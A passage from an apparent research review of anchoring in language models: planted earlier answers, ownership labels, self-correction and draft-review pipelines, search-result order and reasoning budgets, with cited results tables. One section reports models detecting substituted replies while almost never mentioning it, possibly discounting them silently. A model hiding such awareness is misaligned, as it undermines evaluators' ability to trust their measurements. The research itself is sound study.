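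LLaVA-Video-7B was right 90.5% of the time after a planted right answer and 5.9% of the time after a wrong one, which is close to copying. GPT-4.1 followed wrong answers much less, but it also made little use of right ones. These scores show how closely a model follows an answer planted in its turn. High scores after right answers don't show that planting an answer helps, since the conversation already contained the correct answer.

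Li and colleagues replaced original replies in text conversations with the neutral reply "Acknowledged", which had mixed effects, as "Noted." did in the video tasks. Across five models and six kinds of task, the replacement raised scores by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that require calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because later code builds on earlier code. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.149 lower overall with the replacement. Repeating the word to match the length of the original reply made no difference, so shorter conversations don't explain the gains.

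Suresh and colleagues also tested which parts of a planted reply lower accuracy, using 150 questions and three models. Accuracy was no lower after a vague analysis that gave no answer than after "Noted." A false description of the video, followed by a promise to wait before answering, lowered accuracy only in InternVL3.5-8B. An explicit wrong answer lowered accuracy by 24.7 points in Qwen3-VL-8B, 22.7 in InternVL3.5-8B and 6.0 in GPT-4.1, though the drop in GPT-4.1 could be due to chance. In Qwen and GPT-4.1, at least, giving a wrong answer had a larger effect than describing the video wrongly.

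In their unedited conversations, Suresh and colleagues found that models also hold on to wrong answers of their own. When a new clue ruled out an answer that had fitted all the earlier clues, the 14 open models repeated that answer 29% to 65% of the time. Three OpenAI models and Grok 4.3 did so 15% to 29% of the time. Reliance on a good source can't justify these repetitions, because the clues were true and contradicted the answer.

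Models were also less likely to drop a wrong answer the more often they had repeated it. They dropped it 61.5% of the time after giving it once and 23.5% of the time after giving it at least four times in a row. Harder questions produce longer runs of errors, so repetition may not be the whole cause. Asking a model to ignore its earlier answers didn't solve the problem. With that instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on 300 conversations fell from 58.0% to 54.7%.

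### Why the sizes differ

Studies by Ni, by Huang and Zhang, and by Suresh and colleagues all found that a planted answer moves the final answer towards it, which can preserve both correct answers and errors. The size of the effect varied widely. After a planted wrong solution, Ni's model gave wrong final answers to 18% of the boundary questions it had first answered correctly. On Huang and Zhang's moral questions, models kept a planted minority verdict 58% to 71% of the time.

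The choice of questions explains part of this difference. Huang and Zhang used questions on which the model's answers were split, so a model that ignored the planted verdict would still have given that verdict 21% of the time. Ni's figure covers only trials in which the model had already reached the right answer by reasoning, which suggests that it could do so again.

The experiments also worded the request for a final answer differently. Ni asked whether the model wanted to keep or change its answer and told it to reason briefly. Huang and Zhang wrote "To settle it one way or the other, state your final answer", which a model could treat as a request to repeat its earlier answer. Some of the anchoring at rest may therefore come from the model complying with that request. The video experiments asked more clearly for the model's best answer given everything the user had told it, so their large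 losses are harder to explain this way, although repeated wrong answers and small models probably made those losses larger.

Huang and Zhang found that filler protected an answer nearly as well as a real explanation, while Ni found no clear protection from filler. Huang and Zhang's filler came with the planted verdict, whereas Ni's contained no answer. Together with the video results, this suggests that prose can keep a model from changing its answer only when the prose accompanies an answer.

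### What artificial transcripts leave out

Replay keeps the user's messages fixed, but a real user would respond to what the model wrote. Li and colleagues point out that their results don't capture this. Someone who received "Acknowledged" six times in a row would probably complain, and someone who saw an obvious error might correct it before the final turn. Replay therefore measures how a planted reply affects the model but not how it would change the rest of a conversation.

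Planted text can also differ from what a model would write. On the moral questions, planted explanations had close to the same average effect as real minority answers (ratios of 0.40 and 0.42), but individual models differed by up to 39 points in either direction. The difference was larger in the arithmetic task. Pushback made Sonnet 4.6 abandon its own faulty calculations 61 and 78 points more often than in the control, but it corrected only 57% and 38% of the planted ones. The planted calculations were complete and orderly, so they may have looked more trustworthy than the model's own attempts.

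Models may also notice the substitution. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on telling original replies from replies taken from another source. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.80 (chance is 0.5), which means it would rate a replaced reply as more suspicious than an original one 80% of the time. When asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did so unprompted. A model that suspects an answer isn't its own might give it less weight without mentioning this. A replay would then underestimate how strongly the model holds on to answers it wrote.

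## Does it matter whose answer the seed is said to be?

Experimental results conflict on why a model sticks to an answer in its context. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that models defend an answer because the prompt presents it as their own. Ni's replays of worked solutions suggest that the text has much the same effect whoever it is attributed to. Telling a model that its own draft came from somebody else could give a developer a more independent check if the attribution is responsible, but would achieve little if the text is.

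### Changing only the label

Kumaran and colleagues repeated their latitude experiment, but told the model in the second message that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference small enough to be noise. When the message called the answer the model's own, the rates were 13.1% with the answer visible and 32.5% with it hidden. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a drive for self-consistency rather than anchoring on any earlier response.

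A Bayesian observer would do the reverse. The model's own one-letter answer gives it no new information, whereas a matching answer from a second model is some evidence, unless that model is only guessing. But the new message, besides changing the answer's owner, said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, just before giving a precise accuracy for the adviser. This gave the model a reason to ignore the visible answer. A fairer comparison would describe the other model as equally accurate.

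In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three should get a scarce hospital bed. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where each end stood for a strong preference for one option. Wang and Koch first measured how likely each model was to give each number. They then chose a number that the model had some chance of giving but that wasn't its most likely answer, and added it to the question in a line such as "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3". In other versions, they changed only the word "your", replacing it with "the user's" or "another AI assistant's".

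They also compared this line with two others. One was an instruction to consider position 3 and evaluate it carefully, and the other was a statement that some people had suggested position 3 might be reasonable. A model "commits" if the planted number becomes more probable than the model's original choice. The table gives commitment rates in percent.

| Model | Own answer | User's answer | Another AI's answer | "Consider position 3" | "Some people" |
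|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 44.1 | 17.2 | 75.9 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2 | 60.8 | 48.8 | 54.5 | 36.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 89.5 | 46.6 |
| Phi-4 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 10.2 | 96.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 84.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 53.2 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.9 | 73.2 | 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 53.8 | 5.8 |

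Every model adopted the planted number more often when told it was the model's own earlier answer than when told it was another AI's. The gap was 74 points in GPT-4o but 5 in GPT-5.4. No model moved further toward the number when it was presented as the user's answer than when it was presented as the model's own, so sycophancy doesn't explain the pattern. The models had never given the planted answers, and the number always appeared in the user's message, so falsely telling a model that the answer was its own was enough to produce the effect.

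The last five models in the table, which Wang and Koch call newer, responded much less to ownership. But the line about considering position 3 still moved them in 53% to 97% of trials, even though it gives no reason to prefer that position. They may have treated the line as an instruction to choose that number. A small ownership effect therefore doesn't mean that a model judges independently.

Wang and Koch also checked whether "your" or "Note that" was responsible, using 20 of the dilemmas and four models. Qwen-3.7-Max committed in 32.5% of trials with both and 35.8% with "your" alone, but in only 10.0% with neither. GPT-4o committed in 80.6% of trials with both, but in only 24.2% with "your" alone and 13.3% with "Note that" alone. The wording made little difference to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

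Next, they tested whether an adopted position survives a counterargument. A separate prompt repeated the planted number with its label and added an argument for the model's original preference. When a model had committed before, it still favoured the planted number in 26% to 47% of cases, except Qwen-2.5, which did so in 86%. The source of the number no longer mattered. In GPT-4o, the rates for all three sources were about 24%, within one percentage point of each other.

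Wang and Koch conclude that the models defend these positions because they committed to them earlier. The design doesn't support this, because the separate prompt repeated the planted number but left out the model's earlier reply, so the model had no record of having adopted it. Selection may also explain why the source stopped mattering. GPT-4o adopted another AI's position in only 17% of trials, presumably on the dilemmas where it was easiest to sway. Those are also the dilemmas where a planted number is most likely to persist after an argument.

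### The same worked solution under two labels

*Position Matters More Than Channel* provides the evidence that a seed's text matters more than whose answer it is said to be. In the replay experiment, Ni showed the model its worked solution either as its own previous turn or, word for word, in the user's message, attributed to another participant. The table compares the two versions for boundary items, in percent.

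| Outcome | Note after the solution | Shown as own | Quoted as another's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer lost | None | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Right answer lost | Bare wrong note | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Right answer lost | Wrong note with false argument | 20.5 | 16.1 |
| Wrong answer corrected | None | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Wrong answer corrected | Bare right note | 23.3 | 44.8 |
| Wrong answer corrected | Right note with true argument | 71.4 | 80.0 |

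Showing the solution as the model's own turn reduced the effect of a bare wrong note by 22.3 points compared with showing no solution, and showing it as a quotation reduced the effect by 22.2 points. For a false argument, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points. The reductions were also similar for the two labels on the questions whose answer key passed an independent check. Ni notes that the data can't exclude an ownership effect of about five points.

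The comparison with bare notes is a weak test of whether ownership matters, because the model lost almost none of its right answers under either label. Labeling the solution as the model's own could hardly have protected more of them. The false arguments are a better test because they still caused many errors, and the solution protected right answers no better against them when it was labeled as the model's own.

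The results for wrong answers look different. After a bare right note, the model corrected 44.8% of the wrong solutions credited to another participant but 23.3% of those presented as its own. Part of this gap exists without any note. Once the corrections made without a note are subtracted, replaying the solution under another's name reduced corrections by 31.6 points (interval 10 to 53), compared with about 40 under the model's own. Both estimates are very uncertain, so this is only weak evidence of an ownership effect.

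The model may check other people's work more critically than its own. A correct solution survives a careful check, so the label would hardly affect right answers, but a wrong solution would be more likely to fail if it were labeled as someone else's. If so, right answers could be equally protected under either label, as Ni found, even if the label affects how often the model keeps wrong ones.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

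Ni changed the format of the conversation together with the owner. The model's own solution stood in its previous turn, while the quoted one was part of a single user message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that this difference can matter a great deal. Tsui placed the same error either in the model's unfinished reply or in the user's message, and measured the "blind spot":

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

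If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after an error in the user's message and 28% of the time after the same error in its own reply, its blind spot is the relative drop, 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%.

The role and the position of the text changed together, so Tsui doesn't attribute the difference to ownership. Adding the word "Wait" after the error also reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, although the error was still in the model's own reply. Much of the difference may come from whether the model starts a new thought or finishes the one in progress. The difference was also much smaller for mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these when they appeared in a user's message.

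Format can't explain the ownership effects that Wang and Koch found, since they kept the planted number in the user's message throughout. It also doesn't easily explain why Ni found no such effect on right answers. If text in the model's own turn is harder to give up, the model should have kept right answers more often when the solution was in its own turn than when it was quoted. But Ni's quoted version still ended by asking the model whether to keep or change "your answer", although the model hadn't given one. The model may have taken the quoted solution as the answer it was supposed to defend.

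The subject of the questions is a weaker explanation, because ownership mattered for the latitude questions, which are factual. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so a model might rely more on a statement about what it thought before. Wang and Koch ran a small test with 17 factual questions, but it examined how the distance of a proposed answer affects the model, not whose answer it was.

It also mattered in factual debates, but there it usually worked against the model's own answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had copies of the same model answer a question, read each other's responses and answer again. When a model and its peer disagreed, Choi and colleagues measured how often the model switched to the peer's answer and subtracted how often it kept its own. They describe this gap as

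$$\Delta = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{A}$$

where each $\alpha$ is the strength of the model's earlier belief in that answer, each $w$ is the extra weight the answer gets from its label, and $A$ is the model's total belief after the update. Removing the labels makes the two weights equal, so any remaining gap comes from the model's beliefs. Because the debaters are copies of one model, that remaining gap should average zero.

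For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap was 0.608 with labels and 0.024 without them, so the labels accounted for almost all of the model's preference for its peer. Most of the other models and tests also showed a preference for the peer, though Mistral 7B favoured its own answers on school maths problems. An "own" label therefore doesn't always make an answer harder to abandon. A debate prompt may encourage a model to learn from others, while a note about its previous answer may encourage it to be consistent.

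Differences between models fit the disagreement somewhat better. Ownership had an effect in Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o, while Ni found no effect in Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model. But age alone doesn't explain how the models divide in Wang and Koch's table. They count Phi-4, released in 2024, as newer and DeepSeek-V3.2, released in late 2025, as older. Qwen-3.7-Max still showed a 27-point gap between its own answer and another AI's. Wang and Koch acknowledge that they can't separate a model's age from its ability.

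The label's effect most plausibly depends on how much text the model is shown. Kumaran and colleagues showed a single letter, and Wang and Koch a single number. With a bare answer, the model has nothing to evaluate except the source, so the label can have a large effect. Ni showed a full solution, which the model could judge on its merits. When Ni cut the solution down to its final answer, the results moved in the predicted direction. Under a false argument, the model lost 30.9% of right answers presented as its own and 40.3% of those credited to another participant. But the length limit cut off about a fifth of the replies about another participant's bare answer, and the difference could disappear or reverse depending on how those replies would have ended.

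The debates are a problem for this account, because those models exchanged arguments as well as answers and the labels still had a large effect. Reasons in the text may reduce the label's influence in some models or under some instructions, but they don't always remove it.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No published experiment independently varies who the seed is credited to, how much text it contains and where it appears. Such an experiment would need eight versions of each trial, with the seed either a bare answer or a full worked solution, credited to the model or to another model, and placed in the model's turn or in the user's message. Existing methods can change the credit in either position. If the seed is in the model's turn, the next message can say that another model wrote it, as Kumaran and colleagues did. If it is in the user's message, changing "your"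 to "another AI assistant's" is enough.

The prompt should state that the other model and the one under test are equally accurate, and it should end by asking for "the final answer" without mentioning whose answer came before. Half of the seeds should be right and half wrong, and every version should be run with and without a note opposing the seed. Ni's boundary items would suit this test, with Wang and Koch's dilemmas as a second set to check whether moral questions give different results. The models should include Gemma 3 12B, which showed a large ownership effect, and Qwen3.5-27B, which showed none for right answers.

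If ownership matters mainly when the model has nothing else to judge, changing the stated owner should have a large effect on bare answers and a small one on worked solutions, whichever turn contains the text. If format is responsible, moving the text between turns should change the results even when the owner stays the same. If changing the owner affects only wrong solutions, that would suggest that models check their own work less carefully. If Gemma shows an ownership effect in the same versions where Qwen shows none, the published results disagree at least partly because they used different models.

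## Drafts passed from one model to another

Developers build systems in which one model writes a draft and the same model or another one reviews it. The draft then plays the same role as the planted answer that researchers type into a model's turn in replay experiments. Developers rarely type one in themselves. A final answer that is better than the draft doesn't show that the draft helped, because the reviewer might have done just as well by answering the question without it.

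### The argument over self-correction

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a model write an answer, criticise it, and rewrite it using the criticism, up to four times. All the earlier versions and criticisms stayed in the prompt. Scores for GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, such as writing dialogue and making code easier to read. Maths scores barely changed. For 94% of the maths answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. Maths scores rose by 5 points or more only when an outside source could signal to the model that its answer was wrong.

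Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that flaws in the experiments explained much of the reported success of self-correction. Some studies had used the answer key to stop the model from revising once its answer was right, so revision could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the key was used this way, but fell to 38.1% after one round of review without it.

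Other studies had compared methods that use many model calls with a single call. With nine responses each, debate between copies of a model reached 83.0% accuracy on school maths problems, while a majority vote over independent answers reached 88.2%. *Self-Refine* had used a weak first prompt for one of its tasks, writing sentences that contain a long list of words. With fuller instructions in that prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

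Later work found that the effect of revision depends on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five models without outside feedback. On logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, revision removed 66% of the errors on average and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy went from 35.0% to 34.5%. It lost 38% of its right answers and corrected 20% of its wrong ones, which were about equal in number.

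On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard test of expert knowledge, Haiku's final answer was right on 23% of the questions it had first answered correctly and 12% of those it had first answered incorrectly. The two figures would be about equal if the model had ignored its first answer and guessed again, so its revision was close to a new guess. Stav and colleagues didn't have the models try again without the draft, so the gains they reported may come partly from a second attempt.

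Models also revise free answers differently from multiple-choice answers. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six mostly small models the same questions in both forms, with up to five rounds of revision. Free answers improved in the first round or two, but then the models increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. In multiple choice, the models kept their right answers but rarely corrected wrong ones.

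Rahmani and colleagues attribute this to "logit inertia", meaning that the right option starts with such a low probability that later reasoning can't raise it enough for the model to choose it. But the study has no baseline without a planted answer, so the models might have chosen the same wrong letters in a new conversation. Haiku's frequent changes show that multiple choice doesn't always make answers stable. The results may differ because Stav and colleagues had Haiku write a critique before revising, while Rahmani and colleagues only asked the models to review their previous responses.

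### Four conditions and three effects

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, added the missing comparison. In their main setting, a weaker model (the generator) writes the draft and a stronger one (the reviewer) revises it. They measured accuracy in four conditions:

- $x_1$: the generator answers alone.
- $x_2$: the reviewer gets the question and the generator's real draft, with a request to find errors and give its own answer.
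- $x_3$: the reviewer answers alone, using the generator's prompt.
- $x_4$: the reviewer gets the same request as in $x_2$, but with an empty placeholder instead of the draft.

The total gain from the second pass is $x_2 - x_1$. Adding and subtracting $x_3$ and $x_4$ leaves it unchanged, so it splits into three parts:

$$x_2 - x_1 = \underbrace{(x_3 - x_1)}_{\text{re-solving}} + \underbrace{(x_4 - x_3)}_{\text{scaffold}} + \underbrace{(x_2 - x_4)}_{\text{content}}$$

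Re-solving is the gain from having a stronger model answer the question. Scaffold is the effect of the review request and the form of a draft. Content is the effect of what the generator wrote.

In pair 1, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the drafts and GPT-5-mini reviewed them. On the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, 61.6% of the drafts were right, and revision raised this to 79.3%. GPT-5-mini scored 76.3% alone and 74.7% with the placeholder. Of the 17.7-point gain, re-solving therefore contributed 14.6 points, scaffold −1.5 and content 4.5, and the content effect could be due to chance. A developer who measured only the total would have credited the whole gain to the review, although sending the questions straight to GPT-5-mini would have achieved most of it.

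The parts always add up to the total, but their names are an interpretation. The scaffold effect in particular combines the effects of the request's wording and the placeholder, and no experimental condition separates the two.

Pair 2 used GPT-4o-mini as the generator and Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer. Besides GPQA, Ning and colleagues used 451 questions from HLE and 1,054 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The table gives accuracy in percent and the content effect in points.

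| Test and pair | Generator alone | Reviewer alone | Placeholder reviewed | Real draft reviewed | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pair 1 | 61.6 | 76.3 | 74.7 | 79.3 | +4.5 |
| GPQA, pair 2 | 33.3 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 87.4 | −3.0 |
| HLE, pair 1 | 12.6 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 20.2 | +1.8 |
| HLE, pair 2 | 11.3 | 41.7 | 39.9 | 37.5 | −2.4 |
| Code, pair 1 | 50.6 | 61.1 | 87.0 | 83.9 | −3.1 |
| Code, pair 2 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 86.0 | 78.1 | −7.9 |

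None of the four multiple-choice content effects is statistically significant, while both code effects are. In the code results, whether the weak drafts appear useful or harmful depends on the control. In pair 1, the reviewer scored 23 points higher when revising a real draft than when working alone, but 3 points lower than when reviewing an empty stub of code.

Ning and colleagues suggest that a stub turns the task into completing a program, so the reviewer handles input and output properly and submits code that runs. If so, the reviewer can solve more of the problems than its score of 61.1% when working alone indicates. A plainer stub, without the required function's name, worked about as well, so the name wasn't what helped.

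When the models swapped roles, the stronger model's drafts usually helped the weaker reviewer. On HLE, GPT-4o-mini scored 10.0% with a placeholder and 22.0% with drafts from Gemini 3 Flash. But those drafts were right 41.7% of the time, so accuracy fell by almost half in review. On code, GPT-4o-mini's review improved Gemini's drafts, raising the share of problems solved from 43.7% to 51.6%.

### The letter in the placeholder

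For code, the placeholder is an empty function or program. For multiple choice, it is two vague sentences followed by an answer letter, so the control also plants an answer. According to the appendix of *Revision or Re-Solving?*, the letter, from A to D, is picked by a hash, a number computed from the question's text by a fixed rule. The letter is unrelated to the right answer, so it is correct about a quarter of the time on four-option questions.

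If the reviewer copies this letter on a share $w$ of questions and otherwise answers with accuracy $a$, its overall accuracy is $(1-w)a + w/4$, which is $w(a - 1/4)$ lower than with a placeholder that has no letter. This makes the content effect look larger and the scaffold effect look smaller by that amount, but doesn't change the re-solving effect or the total. On GPQA in pair 1, copying the letter on 8% of questions would be enough to produce the entire 4.5-point content effect.

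Comparing real drafts with a random letter could also hide anchoring on the drafts. In pair 2, GPT-4o-mini's GPQA drafts were right only 33% of the time, hardly more often than a random letter. If the reviewer anchored by copying the answer it was shown on 10% of questions in both conditions, the content effect would be less than 1 point.

The letter probably had little influence. Over the four multiple-choice comparisons, the reviewers got 590 of 1,298 answers right with the placeholder and 596 right alone. The placeholder also includes a note that its reasoning may not be relevant, which gives the reviewer a reason to ignore it. But Ning and colleagues ran no version without a letter, so they can't rule out that the review request raised accuracy while the letter lowered it.

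### What the average hides

Gains and losses may cancel in the average content effect, as with any mix of right and wrong seeds. Ning and colleagues compare the questions that the reviewer got right only with the real draft and those it got right only with the placeholder. There are 97 of each across the four multiple-choice comparisons, or 194 in total. Many of these differences are noise, however, because each condition ran once with the providers' default settings. Correctness also differed between the reviewer alone and the reviewer with a placeholder on 166 questions, which is not many fewer.

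The results are more informative when the questions are split by whether the draft was right. This is possible because Ning and colleagues publish how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurred across the four conditions. The table pools both pairs and gives the reviewer's accuracy in percent.

| Questions | Number | Reviewer alone | Placeholder reviewed | Real draft reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
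| Multiple choice, draft right | 296 | 69.9 | 67.9 | 73.6 |
| Multiple choice, draft wrong | 1,002 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| Code, draft right | 833 | 61.8 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Code, draft wrong | 1,275 | 45.7 | 79.3 | 70.2 |

In multiple choice, right drafts added 17 right answers compared with the placeholder, and wrong drafts removed 17. The average effect was zero only because wrong drafts outnumbered right ones by more than three to one. With an even mix, the drafts would have raised accuracy by about 2 points. The loss after wrong drafts could be chance. The gain after right drafts is less likely to be, though it shrinks to 3.7 points when compared with the reviewer working alone. Both pairs also answered the same questions, so the pooled results are less certain than the same number of independent results would be.

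On code, only wrong drafts did harm, lowering the reviewer's score by 9 points. The content effect in pair 1 grew with difficulty, from −0.6 points on easy problems to −3.4 on medium and −5.1 on hard ones. This is partly because the generator solved 69% of the easy problems but only 37% of the hard ones, so the reviewer saw more wrong drafts on the hard ones. If right drafts made no difference at any level, each wrong draft also did more harm on harder problems, lowering the reviewer's chance of success by about 2 points on easy problems and 8 on hard ones.

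Wrong drafts can lower multiple-choice accuracy far more than these figures suggest. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models only wrong drafts and told them to check each draft before solving the problem. On 132 GPQA questions, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of eight open models by 7 to 30 percentage points. For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 35.7%.

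Cheng and colleagues' choice of questions and drafts probably explains much of the contrast. They kept only questions that their drafting models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, much like boundary items. The drafts came from the best of the open models, so the mistakes were presumably harder to spot than those in GPT-4o-mini's two short reasons. Wrong drafts also affected the strongest models less. After one wrong draft, the scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which were tested only on competition maths, changed by between +1 and −6 points.

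Trust in the draft can't explain the whole drop. When the prompt stated that the draft was wrong, accuracy still fell substantially on most of the tests. A reviewer that used this information well should have done at least as well as with no draft, since it could rule out one answer. In a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24, the models' new solutions were also structurally closer to the wrong draft than solutions written from scratch were.

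### Reviewers that accept or reject

In some systems, the reviewer gives a verdict and the model that wrote the draft does the rewriting. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a pilot with 100 olympiad maths problems that kept the same drafts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and changed only the reviewer. The drafts were right on 52 problems. After revision, the number rose to 64 when gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different developer, was the reviewer, and to 58 when the writer reviewed its own drafts. The smaller gain could be chance. The number stayed at 52 when Llama 3.1 8B was the reviewer.

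When it reviewed its own work, Gemini wrongly rejected 18 of its 52 right answers. It kept 15 of them anyway, and the three it changed all became wrong. Its tendency to keep its drafts therefore protected the results from bad reviews. Making the writer revise more often, without improving the reviewer, could have made the results worse. Tanveer did not test gpt-oss-20b alone, so some of the 12-point gain from using it as a reviewer may come from it solving the problems itself and passing hints to the writer through its criticism.

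Current models also have trouble judging code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models each review 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. Seven models, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Each wrong implementation had a correct counterpart written by the same model for the same request, and reviewers told the two apart in 4% to 19% of pairs. The reviewers may have lacked the information needed to find the faults, so these results don't establish that the code anchored them.

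### The order of search results

A model that searches for information can anchor on the first document it finds. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models for this, using small collections of documents about invented people and events so that the models couldn't rely on memory. One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents named Ines Ashdown, which counted as the correct answer, and two named Maren Morrow.

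The first page of results always contained one document for each of the two names and one irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu changed only which name came first. The model saw titles and short extracts, and could take three actions in total to search or open documents. Putting the wrong name first made nine models give the wrong answer more often, with increases ranging from 7.6 points in GLM-5 to 66 points in MiniMax M2.5. Too many responses were missing to determine the effect on the tenth model, Claude Fable 5.

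Real search engines rank by relevance, so some preference for the first result may be sensible. The evidence was also nearly balanced, so the order could easily tip the answer. A small effect doesn't always mean that a model weighed the evidence well. For example, GLM-5 declined to choose a name in 89% of its trials.

The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong name in the 58 trials where it opened the document supporting the right one, but gave it in 43% of the 142 trials where it left that document unopened. Its errors seem to come from stopping too early. MiniMax gave the wrong name in 66% of trials even after opening the right document.

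When Xiao and Yu put the full text of all the relevant documents in the prompt, order had a detectable effect only in Qwen3-Next, at 7.5 points. This suggests that searching makes order matter more, but the two setups also differed in how much evidence the models saw and how much work it took to read it. The size of the effect depends heavily on such details. For Opus 5, it was 7, 36 and 26 points in three versions of the search tool and page design.

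A user's guess can also influence which documents a model finds. In another test, the user named the wrong person, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. The guess lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 42 points, but had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Luna put the suggested name into 79% of its searches, up from 14% without the guess, and the keyword search then returned documents that matched it. Documents supporting the right answer appeared in 20.5% of Luna's trials, compared with 76% without the guess. Comparing the final answer with the retrieved documents would miss this kind of anchoring, because the guess had already affected which documents were retrieved.

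Xiao and Yu then told the models to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis. Accuracy rose by 30 points for Luna and 40 for Sol. MiniMax opened more of the opposing documents after the same instruction, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

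## Does reasoning reduce the effect, and what happens inside the model?

Telling a search agent to look for opposing evidence changes what it reads. A simpler remedy would be to let a model reason for longer before it answers. This gives the model a chance to work out its own answer, but also more room to defend the planted one. The evidence so far suggests that reasoning helps mainly on questions the model can solve from the information it is given, and much less on estimates and judgments.

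### Larger reasoning budgets

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 business decisions that test for six human biases, five of them for anchoring. Each decision comes in two versions, with and without the manipulation. The model picks a numbered option on a scale, ten times per version, and the score is

$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1}$$

where $\mu_T$ is the average option chosen with the manipulation, $\mu_C$ the average without it, and $n$ the number of options. The factor $k$ is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction people move. If an anchor raises the average choice from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.2. The anchoring decisions averaged 0.163, and the average was positive in all seven models.

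Four of the models can reason before they answer. Kraishan requested limits of 0 to 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded how many the models used on average.

| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The limits had little effect on how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 used the same amount of reasoning at every setting above zero. Reasoning can't be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, and both often exceeded the 1,024 limit. Only the Claude Haiku 4.5 experiment comes close to testing rising budgets, and that model used far less reasoning than it was allowed.

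Within these ranges, no model became reliably less biased as it reasoned more. A separate test of the anchoring decisions also found no trend, but it covered five decisions and could easily have missed a moderate reduction. The results don't cover reasoning longer than about 3,400 tokens.

Kraishan then told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five decisions, but the average drop was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Kraishan contrasts this with extra reasoning, which didn't help. But the uncertainty in Claude's overall trend is several times larger than 0.015, so the budget test probably couldn't have detected an improvement this small.

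### Prompts that ask for reasoning

In the SynAnchors experiments, Huang and colleagues tried to reduce anchoring in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The remedy that worked best was a prompt asking the model to set its own criteria for the answer before accepting any reference value. The model wrote up to 128 tokens of reasoning and then answered again. The table compares this prompt with two other remedies by the percentage of questions that counted as anchored.

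| Remedy | Llama, comparison question | Llama, unrelated number | Qwen, comparison question | Qwen, unrelated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Advice to think carefully | 38.3 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
| Fine-tuning on unanchored conversations | 38.3 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 27.5 |
| Reasoning prompt | 19.0 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 50.0 |

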